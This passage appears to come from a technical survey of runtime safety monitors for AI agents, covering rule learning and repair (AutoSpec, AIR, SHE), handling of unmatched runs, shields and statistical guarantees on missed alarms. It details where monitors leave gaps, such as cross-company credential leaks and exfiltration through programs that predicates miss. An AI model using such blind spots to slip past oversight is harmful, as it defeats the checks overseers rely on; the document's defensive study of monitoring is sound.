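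The guarantee applies only to recall. If a rule must also reach a minimum precision, it might have its highest recall at one receiver and its highest precision at another, so it's possible that no receiver will propose it, as in the example with halves A and B. Kekatos and colleagues leave the case of two thresholds open. Selecting candidates on recall alone and applying both thresholds in the third round would avoid the problem in principle, if the search program can list every rule with enough recall.

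Counting a rule's matches in each log separately doesn't help when the steps of a danger are recorded in different logs. Suppose an agent at one company reads a password and passes it in a harmless-looking message to an agent at another company, which publishes it. The read is recorded only in the first company's log and the publication only in the second's, so a rule that requires both events matches nothing in either log. Neither company would propose that rule, and if someone else did, both would report a count of zero. To find it, the companies would have to share the events themselves, with clocks that agree closely enough to put them in order.

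## Finding and closing the gaps in a rule set

Inductive logic programming has exact terms for a rule set that misses no unsafe runs and for one that raises no false alarms. Law, Russo and Broda describe this branch of machine learning as the search for a logic program that, given some background knowledge, explains a set of examples. For a monitor, the background knowledge B records which predicates hold in each labelled run, and the hypothesis H is the rule set. The unsafe runs are the positive examples, and the safe runs are the negative examples.

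- H is complete if B and H together imply every positive example, so that the rules flag every unsafe run.
- H is consistent if B and H together imply no negative example, so that the rules flag no safe run.

On the example log, Rules A and B are not complete, because they miss 48 unsafe runs, and not consistent, because they flag 44 safe ones. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a monitor that flags every run is complete and one that flags none is consistent.

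It may be impossible to catch every unsafe run in a log without also flagging safe ones, as with the 20 missed runs that no predicate separates from safe runs. A rule set that does achieve this may still be worthless. If every unsafe run in the log has unique entries, writing one rule per run catches them all without flagging safe runs, but those rules would catch almost no new unsafe runs.

*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) explains that examples often contain errors, so most systems accept rules that cover many positive examples and few negative ones. Aleph, an older learning system, by default uses the weighted difference from the section on learning rules, with a weight of 1. It calls this score "coverage", a different meaning from those used earlier. Rules A and B score 72 − 44 = 28. Adding a rule raises the score only if more than half of its additional alarms are correct,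 so an engineer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm would have to change the score.

### Scoring what a new condition leaves out

Some gaps arise while an algorithm is learning a rule. When most algorithms add a condition to a rule, they score only the runs that still match and leave the excluded runs to later rules, which the algorithm may never learn. *Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) addresses this with a test that also scores the excluded runs.

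The test measures how many bits it takes to record the labels of a group of runs. A group in which nearly all labels are the same needs few bits, and an evenly mixed group needs about one bit per run. The algorithm may add a condition only if:

bits for all runs the rule matched > bits for runs that still match + bits for excluded runs + bits to describe the condition

For example, the rule for administrator rights matches 100 runs, 80 of them unsafe. Recording which runs are unsafe takes about 72 bits. (The full formula adds a few bits per group for the unknown share of unsafe runs.) The table shows two conditions that the algorithm might add. The second is invented and unrelated to safety.

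| Added condition | Runs still matched | Runs excluded | Bits for both groups | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User did not approve | 80, of which 76 unsafe | 20, of which 4 unsafe | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Odd number of steps | 50, of which 42 unsafe | 50, of which 38 unsafe | 71.5 | 0.7 |

The odd-steps condition raises the rule's precision from 80% to 84%, so an algorithm that scored rules by precision alone might add it, even though the rule would then no longer cover 38 unsafe runs. The test rejects the condition because naming one predicate out of 50 takes 5.6 bits, far more than the 0.7 bits the condition saves.

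Yang and van Leeuwen switched the test off to see what it contributes. They generated 100 data sets of 5,000 cases with 50 yes-or-no features, only one of which affected the label. With the test, the algorithm always learned one rule with one condition, which was correct. Without it, the algorithm learned an average of 12.5 rules with 5.6 conditions each, many of them irrelevant. Switching off the test also produced more and longer rules on 31 standard data sets.

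However, the test barely affected how well the rules ranked cases. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen case of one class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case of the other. On the generated data, ROC-AUC was 0.724 with the test and 0.722 without it. On the standard data sets, the test brought a small gain that could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that the test keeps rules short and free of irrelevant conditions, but not that the rules miss fewer cases.

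The method also helps with gaps because its rules give probabilities instead of verdicts, and an "else rule" gives a separate probability for cases that match no other rule. For the 884 runs that Rules A and B leave unflagged, the else rule would give a 5.4% probability of being unsafe, whereas an ordinary rule set would label them all safe.

However, the way it handles overlapping rules could open a gap. When a case matches two rules, the method estimates its probability of being unsafe as the share of unsafe cases among all those that match either rule. Suppose one rule matches 20 runs, 19 of them unsafe, another matches 300 runs, 6 of them unsafe, and no run in the log matches both. A new run that matches both would get a probability of 25/320, or 7.8%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is 9.1%, so the monitor would raise no alarm. The learning algorithm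 penalises rules that overlap and disagree, but it can't penalise an overlap that is absent from its data.

### Repairing rules from counterexamples

Rules also develop gaps during use, as the agent gets new tools and its developers update the model. Ma and colleagues' tool, AutoSpec, needs the experts' original rules, a library of predicates and labelled traces to repair these gaps. Some labels can come from users who approve or reject the agent's actions during normal work.

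AutoSpec uses AgentSpec's format of triggers and conditions. A rule fires on a single event in a trace, and one firing is enough for the monitor to judge the whole trace unsafe. The repair runs in a loop:

1. Apply the current rules to every labelled trace and collect the counterexamples, which are the missed unsafe traces and the wrongly flagged safe ones.
2. Ask a logic solver for the smallest combination of predicates that holds in the missed traces but not in the wrongly flagged ones.
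3. Use these predicates to generate candidate edits to the rules.
4. Score every candidate on all the labelled traces. Keep the best one if it beats the current rules and start again. Otherwise stop.

The loop also ends when no counterexamples remain, when the rules reach a target F1 score, or after a fixed number of rounds. If two candidates tie on F1, AutoSpec picks the one with higher precision, then fewer unresolved counterexamples, then fewer rules.

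There are four basic edits:

| Edit | Example | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | "deletes files" becomes "deletes files AND is outside the project" | fewer |
| Add an exception | "deletes files" becomes "deletes files AND they are not temporary" | fewer |
| Add a branch | a new rule also flags a command that removes whole folders | more |
| Drop a condition | "deletes files AND is outside the project" becomes "deletes files" | more |

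Reducing a rule's alarms can make it miss more unsafe behaviour, while adding alarms can produce more false ones, so AutoSpec also tries combinations of edits, such as a new branch with an exception that limits its false alarms. When Ma and colleagues restricted it to one edit at a time, F1 on their code traces fell from 0.98 to 0.72. None of the edits changes a rule's trigger, so AutoSpec can't extend the monitor to a tool that no existing rule covers.

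Law and colleagues developed the solver, ILASP. It can learn whole logic programs, including defaults and exceptions, but AutoSpec uses it only to nominate predicates and then rewrites the rules with the four edits. The nomination matters because there are many possible edits. A library of 24 predicates contains 276 pairs and 2,024 triples, and AutoSpec could use each in several ways. When the AutoSpec team replaced ILASP with a simple ranking of predicates by how many traces they matched, F1 fell from 0.980 to 0.203 on the code traces and from 0.933 to 0.758 on the robot traces.

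AutoSpec adapts counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method for writing programs automatically. In that method, a verifier checks each candidate program against a specification and returns an input on which the program fails. If no such input exists, the program meets the specification on every input. AutoSpec checks its rules against labelled traces instead of a specification of safe behaviour. When it runs out of counterexamples, the rules are complete and consistent on those traces, but they haven't been checked on any others.

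### The network-call example

Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with a rule that flags any network call, applied to 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces. In the first round, the rule wrongly flags nine safe scripts that use a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. The solver selects the predicate "is a package manager", and AutoSpec adds it as an exception. In the second round, the rule still misses one unsafe trace. Its script reads credentials and sends them to an outside computer through another program, which the network-call predicate is known to miss. The solver finds that "reads credentials" and "contacts an outside host" both hold in this trace and in none of the false alarms. AutoSpec adds a branch that requires both, and the loop ends.

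The new branch may not close the gap. In the example, the two predicates hold at different steps of the trace, but a rule fires only if all its conditions hold on the same event. As described, the branch would never fire on the trace that prompted it. An engineer could fix this with a predicate that depends on earlier events, such as "has read credentials at some point in this run". AutoSpec allows such predicates, but someone has to write them.

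The exception needs checking as well. It is based on nine safe scripts, but it also stops the rule from firing when a package manager installs untrusted software. No trace in the example includes such an install, so this flaw doesn't lower the exception's score in AutoSpec.

### How much of the log's gap could this method close?

We can use the example log to work out how a loop that maximises F1 would treat the 48 missed runs. F1 is twice the number of correct alarms, divided by the number of alarms plus the number of unsafe runs, which for Rules A and B gives 144/236, or 0.61.

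- **No predicate describes the danger (20 runs).** No edit can separate these runs from safe ones. Ma and colleagues point out that counterexamples left over at the end show where the library needs a new predicate, so the loop at least identifies them.
- **The behaviour is too rare to earn a rule (15 runs).** AutoSpec could add a branch for each of the five kinds. If these raised no false alarms on the log, F1 would rise to 0.69, but each branch would rest on only three runs.
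- **The alarm comes too late (8 runs).** AutoSpec would overlook these, because it counts a trace as caught if a rule fires on any event, even after the damage.
- **The run is in a mixed leaf (5 runs).** Flagging the whole leaf would catch all 5 but add 34 false alarms. F1 would fall to 0.56, so AutoSpec would reject the edit, although the earlier cost calculation favoured it.

Maximising F1 can even widen the gap. Suppose an exception for temporary files removes 20 of the 44 false alarms and 3 of the 72 correct alarms. F1 rises to 0.65, so AutoSpec would accept the exception. But if each miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the total loss rises from 524 to 534. An engineer who cares more about misses should replace F1 with the expected loss, which would only require changing the scoring step.

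### Did the repaired rules generalise?

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on code-running agents and simulated household robots. For the code agents, they used 91 unsafe traces from a benchmark of risky code and 100 safe traces written by a language model. For the robots, they used 100 traces, of which 52 were unsafe. They compared AutoSpec with the experts' original rules, a language model that saw ten labelled examples, AutoSpec without its solver, and a random search for edits.

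| Domain | Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 31 | 1 |
| Code | Language-model classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0 | 12 |
| Code | AutoSpec without solver | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 |
| Code | Random search | 0.536 | 0.974 | 0.692 | 32 | 1 |
| Code | AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2 | 0 |
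| Robot | Expert rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| Robot | Language-model classifier | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 | 9 | 4 |
| Robot | AutoSpec without solver | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 | 26 |
| Robot | Random search | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| Robot | AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

The experts' rules for code caught nearly everything but raised many false alarms, while their rules for robots raised no false alarms but missed two thirds of the dangers. AutoSpec corrected both problems. On the robot traces, it cut the misses from 35 to 3 while raising 4 false alarms.

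The numbers don't fit Ma and colleagues' statement that these scores come from traces AutoSpec did not use for its repairs. In every robot row, the caught and missed traces add up to 52, the number of unsafe traces in the whole data set. If all 52 had been held back for testing, AutoSpec would have had no unsafe traces to learn from. Both of its F1 scores, 0.980 and 0.933, are also identical to those the team reports elsewhere for the traces used in the repairs.

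The code rows also seem inconsistent, since those for the other four monitors imply a test set with 38 unsafe traces, but AutoSpec's precision and false alarms imply 48. Either the team scored AutoSpec on different traces or the table contains an error, so the comparison with the other monitors is unreliable.

The table is therefore best read as a measure of how well AutoSpec fits rules to traces it has seen. The evidence that the rules generalise comes from a separate experiment, which learned rules from a random 70% of the traces and tested them on the other 30%. On the new traces, F1 was 0.957 for code, with 100% precision and 92% recall, and 0.842 for robots, with 80% precision and 89% recall. With 30 robot traces in the test, the most likely counts are 16 of 18 unsafe traces caught and 4 of 12 safe ones flagged, a false-positive rate of one third. These results are still good compared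 with the expert rules' 33% recall on the full robot data, but clearly worse than the table suggests.

A random split also tests the rules only on familiar kinds of danger. The unsafe code traces came from 25 categories with up to four traces each, so most categories in the test were probably also in the training data. The safe code traces may have inflated the measured precision, because the team asked the language model for harmless programs that avoided triggering the predicates. The expert rules still flagged 31 of these programs. Practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules highly, but the ratings concerned readability and trust, so they don't show whether the rules catch unfamiliar dangers. Stronger evidence would come from traces of a different kind, such as failures found by a search like STARLA's.

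### Rules written by language models

An engineer can also ask a language model to write the missing rules. Wang and colleagues found that such rules could match little more than the examples in the model's instructions. On a larger scale, *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) compared rules written by developers with rules written by OpenAI's GPT-5.

AIR handles incidents after they happen. Each rule names a tool that triggers it, describes an incident in ordinary language and explains how to repair the damage. One rule is checked whenever the agent has run Python code. If a sensitive file has been copied into an unprotected folder, the agent must delete the copy and check for others. The agent's own language model, rather than program code, decides whether the incident has occurred, so, as with GAVEL's detectors, only testing shows when the rule will fire.

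Developers wrote their rules from the risk categories in each benchmark. GPT-5 generated its rules from a description of the agent, three of the developers' rules and some examples of risky tasks, and nobody corrected its output. The table shows how many incidents each set of rules detected. The totals differ because the two sets were tested in separate runs.

| Agent | Developers' rules | GPT-5's rules |
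|---|---|---|
| Code | 542 of 567 (95.6%) | 471 of 557 (84.6%) |
| Household robot | 143 of 143 (100%) | 143 of 149 (96.0%) |
| Web browser | 44 of 47 (93.6%) | 39 of 44 (88.6%) |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's rules are nearly as effective as the developers'. But the share of missed incidents is more informative for a safety monitor, and for code it rose from 4.4% with the developers' rules to 15.4% with GPT-5's.

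Even the developers' rules caught only 19 of 30 cases in which a program failed to handle unexpected values. Xiao and colleagues say the rules missed the rest because the agent's code often did not contain the intended bug. This explanation conflicts with their own count, because they defined the 30 as cases in which an incident occurred.

Xiao and colleagues found three faults in GPT-5's rules. Some were too specific, such as a rule about putting a metal fork in a microwave, which could miss other dangerous objects. Others were too abstract, such as a rule that a microwave may cause a fire, and these led to more false alarms. Some called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a file that no longer existed. Xiao and colleagues recommend that people check and correct the rules. They don't report a false-positive rate for GPT-5's rules, so it is unclear how often the abstract ones raised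 false alarms. The developers' rules raised no false alarms on 50 safe robot tasks and 35 safe browser tasks, though the agent completed only 8 of the browser tasks.

*Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026) had language models revise safety rules for part of a self-driving system, with a formal grammar meant to keep the rules well formed. Some models still broke the grammar, and some wrote overly cautious rules that risked overfitting the recorded data. The study concludes that a grammar alone doesn't guarantee safety, because a well-formed rule can still lack support in the evidence.

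AIR also writes new rules for itself. After each incident, the agent describes the risky pattern and adds a rule that blocks future plans that match it. To test this, Xiao and colleagues ran the same tasks three times and let the rules accumulate:

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Rules at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Household robot | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
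| Web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Nine rules stopped 54 incidents in code, so each must have covered several similar tasks. But the experiment used the same tasks every time, so it gives little evidence of how the rules would work on new ones. It also included only risky tasks, so a rule that blocked every plan would have scored perfectly.

### Rule banks updated from past runs

*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses past runs to update both rules and other safeguards around an agent. The system consists of the agent's general instructions, a rule bank, a memory of unresolved failures and a policy for using tools. Each rule has a condition and an action, which can be to allow, warn, block, remove dangerous content or consult a judge.

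In each round, a language model examines the recorded runs, decides which part was responsible for each failure and proposes a small edit to that part. The system keeps the edit only if the agent becomes safer on the test tasks without becoming less useful. This test is stricter about lost usefulness than AutoSpec's F1 criterion, which allows more false alarms if the edit also catches enough additional unsafe behaviour. The stricter test would also reject a worthwhile edit that prevented many accidents but blocked one useful task.

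Qu and colleagues ran 20 rounds on 15 tasks and kept 185 other tasks for the final test. Each task had an ordinary version and several in which someone had tampered with the agent's inputs, tools or memory. To see what each part contributed, the team reset one part at a time to its original state and left the other three updated.

| Version | Unsafe behaviour in ordinary tasks | Successful attacks |
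|---|---|---|
| Before any updates | 25.7% | 8.6% |
| All parts updated | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| All but the rule bank | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| All but the instructions | 19.8% | 7.0% |
| All but the tool policy | 23.0% | 7.3% |
| All but the memory | 26.4% | 7.7% |

Updating the rule bank made the smallest difference to performance on attacks and none to performance on ordinary tasks. The memory, which gives the agent written advice and doesn't test any conditions, had the largest effect on both. Good results for the whole system are therefore weak evidence that automatic updates improve its rules. This includes the result on AgentHarm, where the updated system's score for harmful behaviour fell from 19.8% to 9.8%.

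In one case, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app, and the agent searched for apps and tried to install one. The benchmark labels this unsafe because the agent was only supposed to recommend apps, so the system learned rules that allow recommendations but block installation. Many users would consider the block a false alarm, since they had asked for a download. Repairs are limited by the quality of the labels, and here GPT-5.5 both proposed the edits and judged the runs, so the edits may partly reflect that model's own criteria for unsafe behaviour. Qu and colleagues did, however, include a check that rejects edits designed merely to satisfy the evaluator.

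### What to do with runs that no rule matches

However the engineer repairs the rules, some runs will match none of them. The monitor can let these runs pass, block them, or send them to a slower judge, such as a person or a language model. In the example log, 884 runs trigger no alarm in time, and 48 of them are unsafe. If a false alarm has a penalty of 1 and a miss has a penalty of 10, the total penalty is 480 for passing all these runs and 836 for blocking them all. Blocking has the lower total penalty only if a miss is more than 17.4 times as bad as a false alarm (836/48).

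Blocking by default is also pointless with these two rules. Both have the verdict "unsafe", so the monitor would stop every run. A blocking default makes sense only if some rules have the verdict "safe". Suppose the engineer adds a rule that allows runs which only edit and test files inside the project, and it matches 600 of the 884 runs, including 8 unsafe ones. Of the remaining 284 runs, 40 (14%) are unsafe. This is above the 9.1% threshold, so blocking them is now better than passing them.

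Suppose also that the judge catches 75% of the unsafe runs it sees, wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones and costs 0.1 units per run. The options then compare as follows:

| Treatment of the 884 runs | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs stopped | Runs judged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 48 | 0 | 0 | 480 |
| Block all | 0 | 836 | 0 | 836 |
| Judge all | 12 | 42 | 884 | 250 |
| Pass 600 routine runs, block the rest | 8 | 244 | 0 | 324 |
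| Pass 600 routine runs, judge the rest | 18 | 12 | 284 | 221 |

The last option costs the least here, but the ranking of the options depends on the judge. Judging all the runs costs less than passing them all if each judgment costs less than about 0.36 units. The judge also needs information that the rules don't use, such as the user's request, or it will miss the 20 runs that no predicate describes.

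A judge also takes time. In AIR, where GPT-5 evaluated the conditions, detecting an incident took from 6.9 seconds for the code agent to 11.7 for the browser agent. On safe tasks, the checks raised the household robot's average time from 27 to 40 seconds and the browser agent's from 65 to 91. A coding agent can usually wait that long before its next command, but a car approaching a pedestrian can't, so its monitor needs a default response it can apply immediately.

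Xiao and colleagues suggest calling the judge only when simple rules find a risky pattern, such as a command that deletes files. This reduces false alarms and delay, but it doesn't narrow the coverage gap, because a dangerous run that matches no pattern never reaches the judge. To narrow the gap, the engineer has to send the judge at least some of the runs that match no pattern.

The default also affects which counterexamples the engineer can learn from. If the monitor passes unmatched runs, people discover a missed danger only when they notice the harm or review the trace. If it blocks them, nobody finds out which would have been harmless. Cluitmans had the same problem with braking cars. A judge's verdicts can serve as labels, but rules repaired with them will inherit the judge's mistakes. If people reviewed a random 100 of the 884 passed runs, they would find about five unsafe ones on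 average, which a repair loop such as AutoSpec's could use as counterexamples.

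## What can be guaranteed about missed and false alarms

A rule set that makes no errors on the logged runs can still make errors on new ones. A guarantee has to cover cases that nobody has labelled yet, so it always depends on an assumption about those cases. The strongest guarantees depend on having a complete model of how the system can behave. Weaker ones depend on new runs resembling tested ones, and they limit how often the monitor errs but don't rule errors out.

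### Exact trees for a finite model

If engineers can list every state of a system, every action available in each state, and every state each action can lead to, a program can work out which actions are safe in each state and store them in a table. A monitor that blocks all other actions is called a shield. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that turns such tables into decision trees.

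The tool grows a tree much as an ordinary learning algorithm does, but it ends a branch only when all the states in it have the same set of allowed actions. This is always possible because any two states differ in at least one variable, and a test on that variable separates them. (Two runs in a log, by contrast, can have identical entries but different labels.) The finished tree compresses the table rather than generalising from examples, so it agrees with the table in every state.

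In one example, a car has to follow another car closely without hitting it. The table of allowed actions has 300,000 lines and takes up 418 megabytes.

| Tree | Nodes | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests | 987 | every action in the table |
| Tests based on the equations of motion | 11 | every action in the table |
| Simplified to fewer actions per state | 3 | only slowing down to the minimum speed |

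When used as monitors, the first two trees miss no actions the table forbids and raise no false alarms about actions it allows. The smallest tree also misses no forbidden actions, but it blocks a lot of safe driving.

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to learned agents. Its model gives the probability of each result of an action, so a program can calculate the action's risk. This risk is the chance of a later safety violation if the agent takes the safest available action at every step afterwards. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a threshold. If every action's risk exceeds it, the shield allows only the least risky one. In a simulated three-lane motorway, the table had 232,216 entries and a single exact tree had 555 nodes. A tree that only sorted states by how dangerous they were had 57 nodes.

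The meaning of "safe" depends on the threshold. In the motorway test, the threshold was zero, so every allowed action led only to states from which the car could stay safe indefinitely. In a game on slippery ice, it was 7.5%. Moving north from one square carried a risk of at least 8%, so the shield blocked it. But a threshold above zero limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, each with a 7.5% chance of disaster and no later risk from that action if the agent survives it. The shield allows all ten, and the chance of disaster over the run is 1 − 0.925¹⁰, or 54%.

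Even with a threshold of zero, the tree is complete only for the model. The 11-node tree was so easy to read that Ashok and colleagues found a bug in the original model of the two cars. Until then, an exact tree would have reproduced the bug's consequences. Nobody can list all the states of a coding agent's computer and everything a command might do to them, so this kind of guarantee isn't possible for a coding agent unless engineers confine it to a small set of well-understood actions.

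### Testing a fixed monitor

Without a model, engineers can test the monitor on unsafe cases that played no part in writing or learning its rules. Suppose it catches all of them. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n independent cases in a row is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A high miss rate makes a perfect score unlikely. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

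(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 cases without a miss, an engineer can state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%. The 95% describes the test procedure, because if the true miss rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would finish without a miss.

One rule in *trajectory-judge* caught all 50 faults in which an agent had used the wrong tool. With a test this small, the limit on the rule's miss rate for such faults is still 6%, assuming the 50 faults were independent. The limit on false alarms is calculated the same way, using safe cases instead of unsafe ones.

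Unsafe cases are usually harder to collect than safe ones. When 12% of runs are unsafe, as in the example log, finding 300 unsafe cases takes about 2,500 labelled runs. If the agent improves until only 1.2% are unsafe, it takes 25,000. Engineers can provoke failures with a search, but the limit then applies only to the failures the search produces. If the 300 cases come from running 30 tasks ten times each, with nearly identical results, they give little more information than 30 independent cases, and the limit is closer to 10%.

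Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, use a more general formula that allows for some errors. Let B(k; n, ε) be the chance of at most k errors in n independent cases when the true error rate is ε. An engineer who observes k errors can claim a rate of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if:

B(k; n, ε) ≤ δ

When k = 0, this reduces to the formula above. To limit the miss rate to 1% at 95% confidence, the exact requirement is 299 cases with no misses or 473 with one. Rules A and B missed 48 of 120 unsafe runs, so the limit on their miss rate is about 48%, provided that nobody used the log to write the rules.

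Choosing the best of several monitors on the same test weakens the result, because one of them may have done well by luck. If an engineer tests m monitors, the confidence that all the limits hold falls from 1 − δ to 1 − mδ. With ten monitors and a δ of 5%, the confidence is 50%. To restore it to 95%, each monitor needs a δ of 0.5%, which raises the number of cases required from 299 to 528. Even 1,000 monitors would require only 986 cases, as long as the engineer fixed the list of monitors before the test and the chosen one missed nothing.

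### Shrinking the region called safe

A test may show that a monitor misses too much. Carlevaro and colleagues build the limit into the monitor's design instead. Their method needs a classifier that gives each case a danger score and calls the case safe if the score is below a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off shrinks the region called safe. The procedure is:

1. Train the classifier.
2. Collect n new labelled cases, called the calibration set.
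3. Choose a number r such that B(r − 1; n, ε) ≤ δ.
4. Rank the unsafe calibration cases by danger score, lowest first, and place the cut-off at the score of case number r.

At most r − 1 unsafe calibration cases then remain in the region. Carlevaro and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new case is unsafe and lies in the region is at most ε. They call this region a probabilistic safety region. In one of their examples, ε is 5% and δ is one in a million, which requires 2,064 calibration cases. Their suggested r is 52, so up to 51 unsafe calibration cases may remain in the region.

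The formula in Carlevaro and colleagues' paper limits the chance that a run is both in the region and unsafe, although they describe it in words as limiting the chance that a run in the region is unsafe. The second chance can be much higher. If the region contains 20% of all runs and ε is 5%, up to a quarter of the runs in it could be unsafe. The share of unsafe runs that the monitor misses can also exceed ε. When 12% of all runs are unsafe, an ε of 5% allows the monitor to miss 5 of every 12 unsafe runs, a recall of only 58%.

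The limit can be worthless when unsafe runs are rare. If 1.2% of runs are unsafe, a calibration set of 2,064 contains about 25 unsafe runs, fewer than the 52 needed to place the cut-off. The method then calls every run safe, and the guarantee still holds because fewer than 5% of all runs are unsafe. An engineer who wants to miss at most 1% of unsafe runs should set ε to 1% of the share of runs that are unsafe. If 12% of runs are unsafe, ε is 0.12%, and at 95% confidence the method needs at least 2,500 calibration runs. About 300 of these would be unsafe, the same number of unsafe runs needed to test a fixed monitor.

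The method does not limit false alarms, and a poor classifier may leave a region so small that the monitor flags almost every safe run. Carlevaro and colleagues therefore suggest preparing several classifiers and choosing the one whose region contains the most safe calibration cases. This choice reduces confidence by the same amount as choosing among monitors.

### Safety regions made of rules

Many predicates in an ordinary rule set contain thresholds, although the set has no single cut-off to move. Narteni (2025), in *Reliability Assessment Methods for eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*, adjusts these thresholds until the rules for "safe" match no unsafe case in the data, or as few as possible. Narteni tries three methods. The first tightens the most important conditions for "safe". The second widens those for "unsafe" and labels everything outside them safe. The third joins four rules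 that a learning algorithm had trained to make no errors, then tightens their thresholds.

One data set came from simulations of a line of vehicles that brake automatically and communicate by radio, and the unsafe cases were collisions. The other came from sensors worn by people doing simulated factory work, and the unsafe cases were those where the person was tired. Neither involved a learned system. The table converts the published rates to those of a monitor that flags everything outside the safe region.

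| Method | Vehicles: recall | Vehicles: false-positive rate | Fatigue: recall | Fatigue: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten "safe" | 100% | 87% | 100% | 94% |
| Widen "unsafe" | 100% | 66% | 100% | 80% |
| Tighten error-free rules | 98% | 55% | 100% | 58% |

In the vehicle data, the third method mainly lowered the maximum share of lost radio messages that one rule allowed, from 29.5% to 21.2%. Together with a tiny change to a speed limit, this raised recall from 95% to 98%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 45% to 55%. Narteni repeated the method with Skope Rules and reports a similar improvement for the vehicles, but the published thresholds are looser than the original ones. Looser conditions for "safe" cannot reduce the number of missed collisions, so either the thresholds or the rates must be wrong.

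The first two methods accept only thresholds that leave no unsafe case in the region, so their recall on the data used in the search is necessarily 100%. This does not guarantee the same recall on new cases. To establish an upper limit on the miss rate for new cases, an engineer would have to test the finished rules on separate data.

Narteni used conformal prediction to seek a formal guarantee. This method scores how badly each possible label fits a case. Narteni's score for rules depends on how far inside a rule's boundaries the case lies, how reliable the rule is, and whether other rules overlap it. The method uses calibration cases to set a cut-off that about 95% of correct labels pass. For a new case, it keeps every label that passes, which may be "safe", "unsafe", both if the case is unclear, or neither. On average, the kept labels include the correct one at least 95% of the time.

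Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. For example, runs drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool of 300 are not independent, because each draw affects what remains, but they are exchangeable, because every order is equally likely.

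A 95% guarantee covers all verdicts, including those that keep both labels, so more than 5% of the clear verdicts can be wrong. In Narteni's data on heart disease, the method kept both labels for 76% of patients, which can't count as an error, and exactly one label for 23.9%. The overall error rate was 4.9%, so almost all the errors fell on patients with a single label, about 20% of whom received the wrong one.

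Narteni also used the cases that received only the label of interest, such as "collision" or "disease", to train new rules for that label. Across ten data sets, the precision of these rules ranged from 62% to 98%. For the vehicles, precision was 86% and recall 72%. The guarantee covers the sets of labels but not the rules trained on them, so these rules need a separate test, as the anchors in the social-navigation study did.

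### Evidence that builds up during a run

A runtime monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it would wrongly stop more than 99% of safe 500-step runs. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with LeBet, a method that learns a rule set and stops a run only when the rules have fired persistently.

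Chen and colleagues tested it on a coding agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small language model. The agent attempted 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite and solved only about a fifth. They used 180 runs for learning and 120 for testing. The labels recorded whether the agent solved the task, so the monitor predicts task failure rather than harm. A failed run may do no damage, and an agent may delete a backup while solving its task.

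A language model generated candidate predicates about visible events, such as tool errors, repeated actions and edits to files. Varying the thresholds and time windows and adding the negation of every predicate brought the total to 5,356. The monitor is a set of up to eight rules, each with up to eight predicates, and it either fires or doesn't at each step.

The rule search looks for a monitor that fires on a small share of steps in successful runs and a large share in failed ones. From step 50 onwards, it tracks the share of steps so far on which the monitor has fired. It records the highest share in each successful run and the lowest in each failed run. It then looks for the widest gap between the two groups, ignoring the worst 10% of successes and the worst 60% of failures. The search changes one rule or predicate at a time, mostly where a change could widen the gap, and sometimes accepts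 a worse rule set to avoid getting stuck. Chen and colleagues ran it from 20 starting points for 10,000 rounds each.

The best monitor had seven rules and ten predicates. One rule fires if at least 8 of the last 50 steps repeated an earlier action and failed. Another fires if the agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps earlier, which is true early in every run. In the training data, 31 of 34 successful runs never exceeded a share of 68%, and 59 of 146 failed runs never fell below 88%. The method sets its reference at 78%, halfway between these two shares.

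Since the monitor often fires in successful runs too, one firing means little. LeBet therefore treats each step as a bet that the monitor will fire more often than the reference. The evidence starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by:

- e^λ / (1 − p + p × e^λ) if the monitor fires
- 1 / (1 − p + p × e^λ) if it does not

Here p is the reference, 0.78, and λ is the stake. The method calculates λ from the reference, the threshold and the maximum run length, which gives about 0.328. The multipliers are 1.0655 and 0.768. The bet is fair if the monitor has a 78% chance of firing, because 0.78 × 1.0655 + 0.22 × 0.768 = 1. LeBet stops the run when the evidence reaches 100.

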